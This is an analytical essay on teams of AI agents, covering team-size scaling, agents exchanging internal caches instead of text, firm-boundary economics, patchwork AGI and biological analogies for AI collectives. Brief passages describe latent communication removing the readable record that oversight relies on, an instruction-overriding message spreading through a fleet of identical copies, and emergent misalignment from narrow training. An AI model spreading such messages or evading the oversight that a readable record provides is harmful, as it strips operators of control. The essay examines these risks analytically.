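Few experiments use more than a handful of agents. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine on web research. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. They also fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows with the number of agents to the power of about 1.7. It projects 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one. However, the curve was fitted to teams of about three agents, far fewer than ten, and the projection would not apply to an organisation that found a way to need fewer turns.

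*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on building eight web applications, such as a ticket-booking system and a library catalogue, with the same roles and instructions throughout. For every application, the number of tokens per agent fell until the team reached six to eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues interpret this lowest point as the most efficient team size.

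This result shows which team size uses the fewest tokens per agent, but it is little help in deciding how many agents a customer should want. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size. Suppose one agent builds an application with 10,000 tokens, and eight agents build the same application with 4,000 each. Tokens per agent have fallen by 60%, but the total has more than tripled to 32,000. Larger teams could still be worthwhile if they produced better software, but Wu and colleagues don't report quality for the different team sizes.

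They then tested a structure based on another of Brooks's ideas, the surgical team, in which a few specialists support one lead. A coordinator assigned the work, and specialists contacted one another directly only when their parts depended on each other. On five applications, this team completed an average of 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system that also gives agents job titles. The team used about four times as many tokens as MetaGPT.

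The team's advantage nearly disappeared when it was compared with a single agent, Claude Code. The team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%. They used similar numbers of tokens, but the team took about a third longer. The test covered only five applications, so a difference of under four points could easily be chance. Good organisation seems to have brought the team level with a single agent, which is better than many other teams have done but not yet a reason to prefer a team.

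### Whether better models need fewer partners

If a team has less to add when a single agent already does well, every improvement in models should reduce the demand for partners. Kim and colleagues' web research test provides some evidence for this on a fixed set of tasks. The three newer models in the test had the same score for general ability. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with the best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The team scores were almost the same, so the model that was strongest alone gained least.

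Tran and Kiela's experiments, however, give no sign that stronger models benefit less from working in teams. With 10,000 tokens, the best teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, scored about three percentage points higher than the model did alone. The weakest model gained less than a point on one set of questions and lost nearly two on the other. These differences are small enough to be chance.

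A larger problem with the inference is that people give better models harder tasks. Once a model can reliably fix a bug, its users ask it to write the whole program, and its success rate may drop back below 45%. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a related point, known as Gustafson's law, that people often use extra workers to do more in the same time rather than to finish a fixed job sooner.

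As tasks get longer, a team's speed-up grows only if the work agents can share grows faster than the work that must happen in sequence. Suppose a project has 2 hours of sequential work and 18 hours of shareable work. Eighteen agents finish it in 3 hours, where one agent would need 20, a speed-up of 6.7. If a better model takes on a project with 2 sequential hours and 180 shareable ones, the same team finishes in 12 hours instead of 182, a speed-up of about 15. But if the sequential part also grows tenfold, to 20 hours, the team needs 30 hours instead of 200, and the speed-up is 6.7 again. Reviewing 5,000 contracts is mostly shareable work because agents can split up the contracts, while a long mathematical proof may be mostly sequential because each step needs the one before.

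*The Novelty Bottleneck* gives a reason to expect that adding agents will speed up routine work but do little for difficult work such as making discoveries. In its model, any number of agents can share the routine parts of a task, but a person has to judge the new parts one at a time. The simulations are built on these assumptions, so they can't confirm them, and the argument would weaken if AI systems took over the judgement too.

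Becker and Murphy expected knowledge to increase specialisation. In their full model, the benefit *b* rises with how much people know, and in the example above, doubling *b* raises the best team size from 100 to 400. Human history fits this fairly well, since medicine has far more specialties than it had two centuries ago. But a general AI model, unlike a doctor, can cover many specialties, so better models may raise *b*, which favours larger teams, while lowering *t*, which favours smaller ones. If *b* doubles while *t* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the best team shrinks from 100 members to about five.

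To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to measure *t* directly, by building teams of different sizes from agents trained for progressively narrower roles and comparing them with generalists on the same budget. They would also have to repeat the test as communication becomes more efficient, for example if agents exchange internal states instead of text, because the overhead in these experiments comes from reading and writing messages.

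## Whether AI agents can coordinate more cheaply than people

Proponents of the body analogy expect AI agents to coordinate much more cheaply than people do, and they point to five advantages.

| Claimed advantage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Identical copies | Operators start copies of a model routinely |
| Shared memory | Agents routinely share files and notes |
| Direct exchange of internal states | It works in experiments, mostly with small open models and short questions |
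| Mutual inspection | Developers can read what agents write, but this does not always reveal how a model reached its answer |
| Merging | Developers can combine several models into one, but usually only through further training |

Copying an AI agent already saves the cost of finding, hiring and briefing another worker. The copy will probably also share the original's values and so need less supervision.

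Mutual inspection, in which agents would read one another's internal states, has the least evidence behind it. Proponents think it would make deception very difficult. Today's agents pass instructions, memories and actions between the model and the surrounding software as text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this narrow channel limits the flow of information but also lets developers record and restrict what an agent does. It adds that a model's written reasoning may be a plausible justification produced after the fact. Agents that exchanged numbers instead of text would lose the readable record, and nobody has shown that they would gain a more reliable one.

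### How agents can exchange internal states

For each token it reads, a language model computes lists of numbers called keys and values in every layer. To choose the next token, it compares the current position with the keys of earlier tokens to determine which ones matter, then uses their values. The software stores these lists in a key–value cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The model's next output depends on the earlier text only through this cache, so a second copy of the model that loads the cache can continue as if it had read the text itself.

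*Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a simple way of doing this. The software joins agent A's cache to the cache of agent B's instructions, renumbers the positions as one sequence, and lets B continue from the combined cache. Both agents run the same model, so their caches are compatible.

Another method sends the output of the model's last layer. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), a small trained network adjusts these numbers, and the software inserts them into the receiving agent's input between two markers.

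### Experiments with identical models

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built whole teams that worked this way without extra training. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all running the same model, worked on each question one after another. Only the solver wrote text. Each of the other three fed its last layer's output back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, and then passed its cache to the next agent.

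These teams were about four times as fast as the same teams using text, and they wrote 71% to 84% fewer tokens. This gain was much smaller than the researchers' theoretical estimate that reasoning in this form could be 236 to 471 times as efficient as text.

Sharing caches instead of text changed accuracy little. On six general tests with three sizes of model, the chain of four agents did better with caches than with text in 13 of 18 comparisons, usually by a few points or less. On medical questions, working as a team raised the largest model's score from 64.7% to 80.3% with text and 80.7% with caches. The cache-sharing chain was slower than a single agent in 15 of the 18 comparisons.

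Even when exchanging caches raises a score, the receiver may not have used the sender's work on the problem. Zhang and Emu (2026) tested this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* by replacing the message with one the sender had produced for a different problem. They used Zou and colleagues' method with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Test and model | Total effect of messages (points) | Effect of a message about another problem | Added by the relevant content |
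|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 4 billion | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition mathematics, 8 billion | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| School mathematics, 4 billion | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School mathematics, 8 billion | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

On competition mathematics, more than half the gain remained when the message was about a different problem. Zhang and Emu suggest that such gains can come from extra computation, among other causes. In the third row, relevant content helped, but receiving any message at all hurt slightly more. The samples were small, with 40 to 100 problems per row, and the content effects for the larger model could be due to chance. Still, the test shows that judging by a team's score can greatly overestimate how much information its members are sharing.

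### Experiments with different models

Different models arrange their internal numbers differently, so one model's cache is of little use to another without translation. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to translate between them. Both models read the question, and the network combined their caches and added the result to the receiver's own. When the translated cache replaced the receiver's instead, the receiver got about 21% of the multiple-choice questions right. Adding it to the receiver's cache raised this to 45%, and letting the network choose which layers to change raised it to 48%.

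A receiver model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher, across three different partners, when the two models' caches were combined than when the partner sent text. In one pair, the partner took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, while combining the caches took 0.09 seconds.

Pairing the receiver with a second copy of itself produced about three quarters of this gain. The receiver averaged 41.5% over four tests with extra training but no partner, 46.4% with the copy as its partner, and 48.0% with a different model. This is weak support for combining specialists, although the different model was another small general model and not an expert in anything.

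In these experiments both models read the same text, which is unusual for agents that have divided up a job. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, therefore send a summary of what the receiver lacks. In early experiments where the models had different contexts, sending this summary was 8.5 times as fast as sending text. Their smallest translator is 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for Fu and colleagues' version. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) requires no training for certain pairs of models whose caches have matching shapes, and it shortened the wait for the first token by a factor of up to 12.2.

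How much an agent has to send depends on what the receiver already knows. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model sent its cache, which had 288 parts, to a copy of itself. When the copy could also see the question, it scored 88.3% on school mathematics with 10 parts and 91.7% with all 288. When it could not see the question, its accuracy was still low with 150 parts. Brief messages seem to work mainly between agents that already share the background.

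Chen and colleagues then trained translators between models of different sizes. Receivers that never saw the question answered 82% to 91% of the school mathematics problems correctly from the translated cache, compared with 19% to 57% from a text message. This comparison makes text look weaker than it is, since a sender can copy the question into its message. The translators did best on the kinds of task they were trained on. When the receiver could see the question, text messages worked better than the translated cache on a test of general knowledge for all six pairs of models.

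A three-agent experiment came closer to real teamwork. Two agents each read a document before seeing a question, and a third then had to answer one that required both documents. In one configuration, the third agent gave exactly the right answer 56% of the time when it received the other agents' caches and 24% when it received the documents themselves. A single agent given the question and all the documents together did so 36% of the time. The data processing inequality implies that the caches contained no more information than the documents, so the advantage must come from how the system represented the information, and probably in part from the translator, which Chen and colleagues had trained for this task.

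### Why direct exchange favours insiders

Chen and colleagues' method needs two translators for each pair of models, one in each direction, so ten different models would need 90. Communicating in text requires no translators because every language model already uses it. Text is the kind of common standard that Bostrom expected mental modules to need.

Caches are also much larger than the text they represent. In the model that Chen and colleagues used for the copy experiment, each token's cache holds 288 keys and 288 values, each a list of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 147,000 bytes for a token that takes up about 4 bytes as text. The cache for a 10,000-token document is therefore about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 40 kilobytes for the text. Sending the cache over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take 12 seconds, and the receiver could probably read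 the text again in less time. Sending it over a 400-gigabit-per-second data-centre link would take 0.03 seconds.

Privacy is another obstacle, because a cache can give away most of what the sender has read. Chen and colleagues' receivers could use caches to solve problems they had never seen. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could protect privacy, since no readable text changes hands, but a company would still hesitate to send one to a competitor's agent.

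For all these reasons, direct exchange is likely to be cheapest among copies of one model, in one building, under one owner.

### Coase and the boundary of an agent

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because coordinating by buying and selling is costly. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate and draw up contracts. An employer avoids much of this by hiring somebody under one broad contract and then directing their work. But managing people is costly too, and the cost tends to rise as a company grows. A company therefore expands until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying it from outside.

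Proponents of the body analogy apply this reasoning to minds. A mind can keep an ability inside itself or rely on another mind for it, and should do whichever takes fewer resources. Better communication may not break minds up into specialists, they argue, because it makes it easier both to rely on other minds and to manage abilities internally. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which could make companies larger or smaller depending on whether it did more to reduce the cost of organising work inside them or of buying it from outside.

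Suppose an agent needs a legal check. An outside specialist would charge $100, and finding, briefing and checking the specialist would cost another $30. Doing the check internally would cost $110, plus $25 for coordination.

| | Buying outside | Doing it inside | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $130 | $135 | Outside |
| Better communication mainly helps outsiders ($10 and $20) | $110 | $130 | Outside |
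| Better communication mainly helps insiders ($25 and $10) | $125 | $120 | Inside |

Human history gives some reason to expect larger organisations. Communication has improved enormously over the past two centuries, and the largest companies and states have grown. Economies have not broken up into one-person firms. If direct exchange works best among copies under one owner, it should also favour larger organisations. A large owner could still run many specialists, but would be under less pressure to buy from independent ones.

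Proponents also argue that the distinction between outsourcing and being absorbed disappears as both costs approach zero. A liver cell has in a sense outsourced nearly everything, including its own reproduction, and has also been completely absorbed. Likewise, an economy of many small firms that coordinated perfectly would act as one firm. This is plausible as an account of how work is organised, but it ignores ownership. Even if two firms can sign contracts at no cost, one may still want a higher price and the other a lower one. Easier communication makes them one unit only if it also removes that conflict of interest.

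### What more bandwidth makes cheaper

Even proponents consider the term "transaction costs" too broad, because paying is usually easy. The harder parts are finding a partner, explaining the job, checking the result and keeping control while the work goes on.

Fast communication makes searching for suppliers much easier, because an agent can ask a thousand of them for offers in seconds. But the agent still has to judge the offers. At 500 tokens each, a thousand offers come to 500,000 tokens, and a supplier's description of itself is poor evidence of its quality.

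Some jobs take longer to explain than to do. An agent that could pass on its internal state would save part of that effort, because the background would come with the request. But it couldn't pass on a specification that nobody has worked out yet. In research, the question often changes as the work goes on, so a buyer can't describe the finished product in advance.

Some work is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku, which takes about a minute, but making sure that a 200-page safety analysis has overlooked nothing may take almost as long as writing it. With more bandwidth, the checker can receive more material but still has to examine it. Receiving the supplier's internal state would not solve this either, since a dishonest supplier could send a misleading one.

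A manager can move an employee to another project, but a contractor may want to renegotiate first. Control over AI agents depends on who holds the weights, the permissions and the computers. A faster connection doesn't let a customer of another company's model retrain it or stop the company from withdrawing it.

More bandwidth makes it easier for agents to find suppliers and somewhat easier to specify work, but helps much less with checking and controlling that work. Human companies mostly buy standard products with simple interfaces and keep open-ended work for employees. Agents may well do the same, buying weather data or translations from outsiders and leaving research to copies of themselves. Law is a partial exception, since companies often use outside lawyers for open-ended advice. This may be because companies need such advice only occasionally, the stakes are high, and licensing restricts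 who can give it.

### Trading and working with strangers

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) tested how well agents deal with outsiders in a simulated market. Agents acting for customers and agents acting for businesses searched, exchanged messages and made purchases. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search system had already found suitable businesses. Results got worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering better quality. Manipulation, such as invented credentials, worked on some models.

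Communication in this market was fast and almost free, so the losses came from poor judgement. Customers' agents could have compared many offers but often didn't. A market that rewards speed over quality gives agents little reason to become excellent specialists. Newer models may choose better, and a marketplace could remove the reward for speed by revealing all offers at once.

*The Collaboration Gap* reported that models that do well alone often do worse together. It also tested pairs of different models. Two agents, each with an incomplete copy of a maze, had to agree on a route. Some small models that could solve mazes alone failed almost completely with certain partners. Having the stronger agent start and later hand over to the weaker one recovered much of the lost performance. A maze takes very little text to describe, so limited bandwidth is very unlikely to have been the problem.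 The agents needed a shared way of describing positions and settling disagreements, and the stronger one probably supplied it by going first.

Copies of one model start with many of the same habits, so they avoid some of the trouble of coordinating. Agents built on different models could get part of this benefit from common rules, much as traders benefit from standard weights and contracts.

### The patchwork hypothesis

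A market of this kind could matter even before anybody builds a fully general agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, which holds that general ability may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills and tools, rather than in any single agent. For example, one agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures, a third run the calculations and a fourth write the report.

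Part of the argument is that the strongest general model costs more than most tasks justify, so companies have reason to use cheaper, narrower agents and connect them. Each new agent adds skills, and the group's abilities could grow without anyone planning or noticing it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to examine groups as well as single models. They propose controlled markets for agents, with records of what agents do and systems for tracking their reputations.

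The hypothesis is a reason to take collectives seriously, but it is weaker than the claim that agents will become like cells. A patchwork can consist of agents that work for several groups and can leave at any time. It may also be temporary, because it loses its advantage if one model later learns all the skills, as many narrow models have already lost theirs to general ones. The group also has to coordinate well enough to use its combined skills, and the experiments with strangers suggest it often will not.

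### The limit set by distance

More bandwidth lets an agent send more each second, but no message can travel faster than light. The table gives the one-way delay at the speed of light in a vacuum, and how much an agent could write in that time at 100 tokens a second.

| Path | Distance | Delay | Tokens written meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a large data centre | 1 km | 3.3 microseconds | Far less than one |
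| Halfway round the Earth | 20,000 km | 67 milliseconds | About 7 |
| Across a sphere two astronomical units wide | 299 million km | 17 minutes | About 100,000 |
| To the nearest star beyond the Sun | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years | About 13 billion |

An astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the sphere in the third row would just enclose the Earth's orbit. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre than in empty space, which raises the delay halfway round the Earth to about 100 milliseconds each way.

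Proponents have used less accurate figures. They put the signal delay for a mind the size of the Earth at seconds, which is more than ten times too long. They described a sphere built around the Sun as several light-minutes across, but one as wide as the Earth's orbit would be nearly 17 light-minutes across. They also equated a mind with a radius of ten astronomical units with the inner solar system, but such a mind would extend past the orbit of Saturn, and a signal would take 83 minutes to travel from its centre to its edge.

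For agents that exchange whole messages, transmission delay on Earth hardly matters, because writing a message takes much longer than sending it. Delay matters more when the parts of a system are more closely integrated. Suppose two halves of one model had to exchange results in each of 60 layers for every token. Over fibre, this would add about 0.3 milliseconds per token inside a data centre, but 6 seconds if the halves were on opposite sides of the Earth. A tightly connected system would therefore have to be physically compact or run slowly, while a group of agents that exchange only finished results can spread out.

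A part of a collective has to decide for itself when events move faster than it can ask a question and get an answer. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table. If a robot had to consult a model on the other side of the world, the signals alone would take half that time, so it needs to react locally. A question sent across the sphere around the Sun would take 33 minutes to answer, so even an urgent repair would need a local decision.

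*An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems* (2021) concludes that distant parts of an AI system will become separate agents. Its premise is that an AI system has to keep learning from data about particular places. Moving the data takes time, so at any moment different parts have different information, and the essay predicts that these differences will lead to different purposes. In its hypothetical example, a system sends part of itself far away. By the time that part returns, both sides have changed, and each may hesitate to share security secrets with the other.

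The weak step in the essay's argument is the move from different information to different purposes, which the essay doesn't present as certain. Nervous systems also contain parts that act on local information. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem correct posture quickly, while slower, higher parts of the brain influence them. Few people would call the spinal cord a separate agent. Parts can make local decisions and still share a purpose if they report to one another often enough to notice when they diverge. The returning part is a harder case because it may have changed in ways that neither side can check.

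Reacting locally also requires much less than self-sufficiency. The robot can catch the cup and still rely on a distant model for its plans, repairs and electricity. A part needs to be self-sufficient when it could face a fatal problem that help would arrive too late to solve. This is why proponents expect self-sufficient minds at the edges of a civilisation. Even a probe near the closest star would get an answer from Earth only about eight and a half years after asking a question. It could carry an enormous library, but it would also need the general ability to use it, so a narrow specialist could not survive alone.

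## When a group of agents becomes a single unit

A group can benefit all its members without being a single organism. Biologists distinguish three conditions. In mutual benefit, each member does better with the others than it would alone. In obligate dependence, a member can't function without the others. In a transition in individuality, the group reproduces as a whole. Groups then differ from one another, pass on their differences and leave more or fewer descendants, so natural selection can act on groups.

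Each condition can occur without the next. Slime mould amoebae benefit from building a stalk together, but they live apart most of the time. Fig trees and fig wasps can't reproduce without each other, because the wasps pollinate the figs and their young grow inside them. But they don't reproduce as a unit, since the tree makes its own seeds and the wasp lays its own eggs.

| Case | Can a member live alone? | Does the whole reproduce as a unit? |
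|---|---|---|
| Slime mould | Yes, for most of its life | Only loosely, since the spores become separate amoebae again |
| Fig tree and fig wasp | Yes for a time, but neither can reproduce without the other | No |
| *Volvox*, a green alga that forms hollow balls of cells | Most cells swim but never divide | Yes, through a few large reproductive cells |
| Honeybee colony | No, a lone worker soon dies | Yes, when a queen leaves with a swarm of workers |
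| Liver cell in a human body | No | Yes, the body does, through eggs and sperm |

The alga *Volvox carteri* shows that a part can lack an ability without having lost it permanently. Each colony has about 2,000 small cells that swim and about 16 large ones that reproduce. If a mutation disables one particular gene, the small cells grow and start to reproduce too. The closest AI equivalent is an agent that could do the whole job but has instructions not to.

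Dependence can also be unequal within one group. Honeybees are eusocial, meaning some members of a colony reproduce while others work and raise the young. A honeybee queen can't start a colony without workers, but queens of many ant species can start one alone by living on their reserves until the first workers hatch.

### How dependence becomes hard to reverse

Living in groups can be easy to evolve and easy to lose. In the laboratory, disabling one gene is enough to make baker's yeast grow in clusters, and when conditions favour single cells again, mutants that live alone can take over. *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (Libby and Ratcliff, 2014) proposed that groups become permanent through ratcheting, in which cells gain traits that entrench them in group life. These traits help a cell in a group but harm one living alone, as NASA's *How did multicellular life evolve?* explains.

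*Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (Libby, Conlin and colleagues, 2016) models cells that can switch between living in groups and living alone. Conditions alternate between favouring groups and favouring lone cells. A cell's fitness, which determines how likely it is to reproduce, starts at 1 in the favoured way of life and 1 − *c* in the other. If *c* is 0.1, a cell that leaves its group when conditions start to favour lone cells gains 0.1 in fitness.

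Now suppose that the group's cells had already acquired a mutation that raises their fitness by *s* when conditions favour groups. In the model, it also raises their fitness by a fifth of *s* when conditions favour loners, but any descendant that goes back to living alone loses *s*. The gain from leaving is then

(1 − *s*) − (1 − *c* + *s*/5) = *c* − 1.2*s*.

When *s* is 0.05, the gain from leaving falls from 0.1 to 0.04 with one such mutation and to −0.02 with two, so leaving becomes a disadvantage even when conditions favour loners.

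Leaving can also become rarer. In simulations where conditions kept favouring groups, the chance of a cell switching its way of life fell from one in ten per reproduction to about one in a thousand. The two effects reinforce each other. When conditions alternated every ten generations and both ways of life had a 10% disadvantage in the wrong conditions, populations grew fastest with a switching rate of about 20%. When the disadvantage for group cells was reduced to 7%, the best switching rate dropped below one in a million.

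The ratchet doesn't always help. When *c* was 0.5 instead of 0.1, it made no visible difference during the simulation. Libby and colleagues also point out that a ratchet would harm a slime mould, which can colonise new places only if its spores go back to living as single cells.

### What could act as a ratchet for AI

Training agents together is one way a group might become a single unit. Like the experts inside a standard mixture-of-experts model, agents that developers train as a team might come to depend on one another, for example by relying on abbreviations and habits that no outsider shares. But developers who noticed this dependence could probably reduce it with different training, as researchers did for the experts.

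Losing skills is closer to what happens in the biological model. Narrow training made some mathematics models better at problems like those they practised on and worse at harder ones. If other agents in a fleet (a group under one operator) can solve the harder problems, the loss doesn't matter until an agent has to work alone.

Shared infrastructure could keep agents in a fleet even if they retained all their skills. An agent that leaves may lose access to the fleet's memory, payment account and message system, and would have to replace them before it could do much.

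Developers can reload the weights of an old generalist model, so a ratchet for AI would have to act mainly on the organisation around the agents. After several years, the old model might be too weak to compete, and staff might have designed every job around narrow agents. Many banks still run programs in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because replacing them would require changing so many other things.

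Operators also have the same reason as the slime mould to avoid a ratchet. If jobs vary, an agent that can switch roles is worth more than one that can't. Ratchets are more likely where the same work continues for years.

### Running one agent alone

Suppose 50 agents run an online shop, and one of them only tests the payment software. Somebody copies this tester to a separate machine and asks it to run the shop.

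With its old instructions, the agent would wait for software to test. If it succeeds once somebody rewrites those instructions, only its context made it dependent. If it also needs the customer records, the suppliers' contact details and access to the bank account, it depended on permissions too. If it has all of these and still fails, the cause is probably in its weights. The agent should be free to start copies of itself during the test, because otherwise it might fail only for lack of time.

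An agent that fails at every stage is like a liver cell. An agent that runs on a general model should recover once it has suitable instructions and access, even if its role in the fleet was extremely narrow.

The fleet depends less on the tester than a person depends on their liver. If the tester disappears, the operator can start another copy within seconds, but a person who loses their whole liver dies without a transplant.

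Proponents of the body analogy also argue that a mind is an individual only in a weak sense if others can rewrite it against its will. This is true of today's agents, since operators can change their context and often their weights. But the company that runs the agents holds this power, so they lack independence for a reason other than having given it up to a collective of agents.

### Reproduction as a whole

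In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the biologist Paul Rainey examines the conditions under which AI could take part in a transition in individuality. Most accounts of such transitions begin with separate lineages that join. In a fraternal transition the partners are relatives, as when cells formed the first multicellular bodies. In an egalitarian transition they are unrelated, as when a bacterium living with another microbe became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy.

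Rainey adds an autogenic route, in which a lineage produces a new part itself and then brings it into its system of reproduction. AI could be such a part because people make it. His proposed unit would include both people and AI, so his argument applies only indirectly to groups that contain only AI agents.

Such a unit would have to meet the usual conditions for natural selection. The combinations of people and AI would have to differ, produce offspring that resemble them, and owe some of their reproductive success to the traits they pass on. In Rainey's example, society ensures that every child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. The AI doesn't have to become part of human DNA as long as children reliably inherit it this way.

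Present AI doesn't meet these conditions. According to Rainey, language models persist and improve as developers retrain them, but they don't reproduce independently. They can influence which people do well, and this may prepare the way for a transition, but a person and an AI don't reproduce as a unit. Parents do pass devices and accounts to their children, but Rainey treats this as cultural inheritance aided by technology.

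His discussion of businesses is more relevant to groups of agents. Firms compete but don't normally reproduce. If portable AI systems held a firm's routines, knowledge and rules for making decisions, somebody could copy those systems to a new site and recruit new staff. The resulting firm would resemble its parent, and markets could favour firms that produced many successful descendants.

A fleet of agents comes somewhat closer to this already. An operator can copy its instructions, notes and weights for a new customer, vary the copies and keep those that earn the most. But the fleet's parts don't have to succeed or fail together. The genes in a liver cell normally reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm, whereas an operator can take the planner from one fleet and the tester from another, or replace every model and keep the instructions. As long as parts can move this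 freely, developers can select them one by one instead of keeping or discarding the whole fleet.

Rainey also warns that whoever starts a transition may not end up in charge. The mitochondrion's ancestor lost most of its genome and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. People could likewise become an essential but subordinate part of a combination they created.

### Why bodies have less conflict than slime moulds

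Members of a group can compete even when the group is useful to all of them. Some bacteria form floating mats by producing a kind of glue. According to NASA, a cell in a mat can save resources by not making glue and still benefit from the mat. If enough cells do this, the mat falls apart.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a rule for when helping can evolve. A gene for helping spreads if

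*rB* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the same gene.

In a body that grows from one cell, the relatedness between cells, *r*, is 1 apart from new mutations, so a cell's sacrifice can evolve whenever the total benefit exceeds the cost. A slime mould instead forms from nearby cells, which may be unrelated. If ten unrelated strains join in equal numbers, *r* averages about 0.1, and the benefit has to exceed about ten times the cost. Some strains contribute less than their share of cells to the stalk, which dies, and more to the spores.

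Starting from one cell also limits the damage from later mutations. A cheating mutant may spread through the body where it arises, but if it founds a new body, every cell there inherits the mutation, and a body of cheats does badly. Libby and colleagues note that groups that don't develop this way have evolved other defences, such as policing and genes that make their carriers favour one another.

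Cancer gets around these protections. Cells mutate as they divide, and a line of cells can spread by multiplying faster than its neighbours, even though it harms the body. The line usually dies with its host. Rainey describes exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, where cancer cells pass from one animal to another and evolve as independent lineages.

Mutation only partly explains cancer. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, also describe it as a loss of connection between cells. Cells exchange electrical signals that help them build and maintain organs, and a cell cut off from these signals may go back to pursuing its own growth. Forcing cells to reconnect has suppressed tumour growth, even when the cells had strong cancer-causing mutations.

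Some researchers conclude that having the same genes doesn't make a group an individual. A colony of genetically identical bacteria isn't one, and tissues within a single body often compete. Identical genes aren't necessary either, since planarian flatworms are individuals although their cells differ genetically, and cells from distantly related species can cooperate in one artificially combined body.

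### What identical weights do and don't guarantee

Copies of a model have an advantage over cells, because weights don't mutate when an operator copies them correctly. Software can check that a thousand files are identical bit for bit. If nobody trains the copies further, their weights stay the same however long they work.

But Hamilton's rule works through genes that spread when they help their own copies. Helping another copy doesn't spread a model's weights unless developers select or train models on that result. So identical weights are only loosely equivalent to a relatedness of 1.

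Agents with the same weights can have opposing goals. A chess program that plays itself uses the same weights on both sides, and each side tries to beat the other. Two copies of a language model can also negotiate against each other, one for a buyer and one for a seller. Their shared weights give them similar skills and habits, but their goals depend partly on their instructions.

Identical copies also share weaknesses. A message that tricks one agent into ignoring its instructions and forwarding the message would probably work on the next copy too, so it could spread through the fleet without changing any weights. The same wording would be less likely to work on different models, although they also share some mistakes.

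Proponents of the body analogy expect alignment, the work of giving AI systems the intended goals, to do for a collective what internal policing does for a body. The comparison holds only if alignment works on every specialist and keeps working as their contexts change.

### Superorganisms of copied minds

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gave an early argument that copying emulations (uploaded human minds) would produce tightly unified groups. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are willing to sacrifice themselves for their common aims.

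The economic advantage comes from saving and deleting emulations. An operator saves an emulation when it is rested and concentrating well, starts a copy from that moment for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. If an emulation averages a quarter of its peak output over a full day, including sleep, running only fresh copies from the peak would produce four times as much work on the same computers. For longer jobs, the operator could let one copy learn the background, save it again, and divide the remaining work among copies of that version.

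Superorganisms could also improve their members faster by trying different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keeping the best copies and deleting the rest. Because all copies of a saved state begin with the same motives, an operator could test that state thoroughly and delete each copy before experience changed its values.

Shulman expected that in an unregulated market, owners would keep copying emulations until each one earned barely enough to rent its hardware. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let superorganisms outbid emulations that refused deletion. A country could forbid the practice, but its economy might fall behind those of countries that allowed it. He concluded that superorganisms would tend to dominate unless a global authority prevented it, and that they might make such an authority easier to create.

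The argument depends on emulations accepting deletion. Shulman thought some people already held views compatible with this. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Operators could select people with such views and strengthen those views afterwards.

Current AI systems don't need this step, because operators routinely start and end copies without asking them. Part of Shulman's argument is therefore more practical for AI than for emulations. But his superorganisms don't require specialists, and their members can all come from one saved state.

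A later extension of the argument covers specialisation. The best accountant and the best surgeon are different people with different values. A group of emulations can therefore choose the best worker for every task or copy one person whose values it trusts, but it can't fully do both. Copies of an AI might avoid this trade-off by learning different fields while keeping the values they started with. AI collectives could then grow larger than emulation collectives, though better ways of coordinating emulations might close much of the gap.

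If this is right, specialising need not increase conflict, which would remove a serious obstacle to the body analogy. But that holds only if training in a field doesn't change an agent's values. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Ordinary professional training may be much safer, but developers would have to test each specialist.

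Shulman's method of deleting copies before they change also fits poorly with agents that work for a long time. An agent that has worked with one client for a year is valuable because of the changes to its notes. The operator can save and test it at intervals, but the more experience it retains after a test, the less that test reveals about it.

### Whether similar agents cooperate

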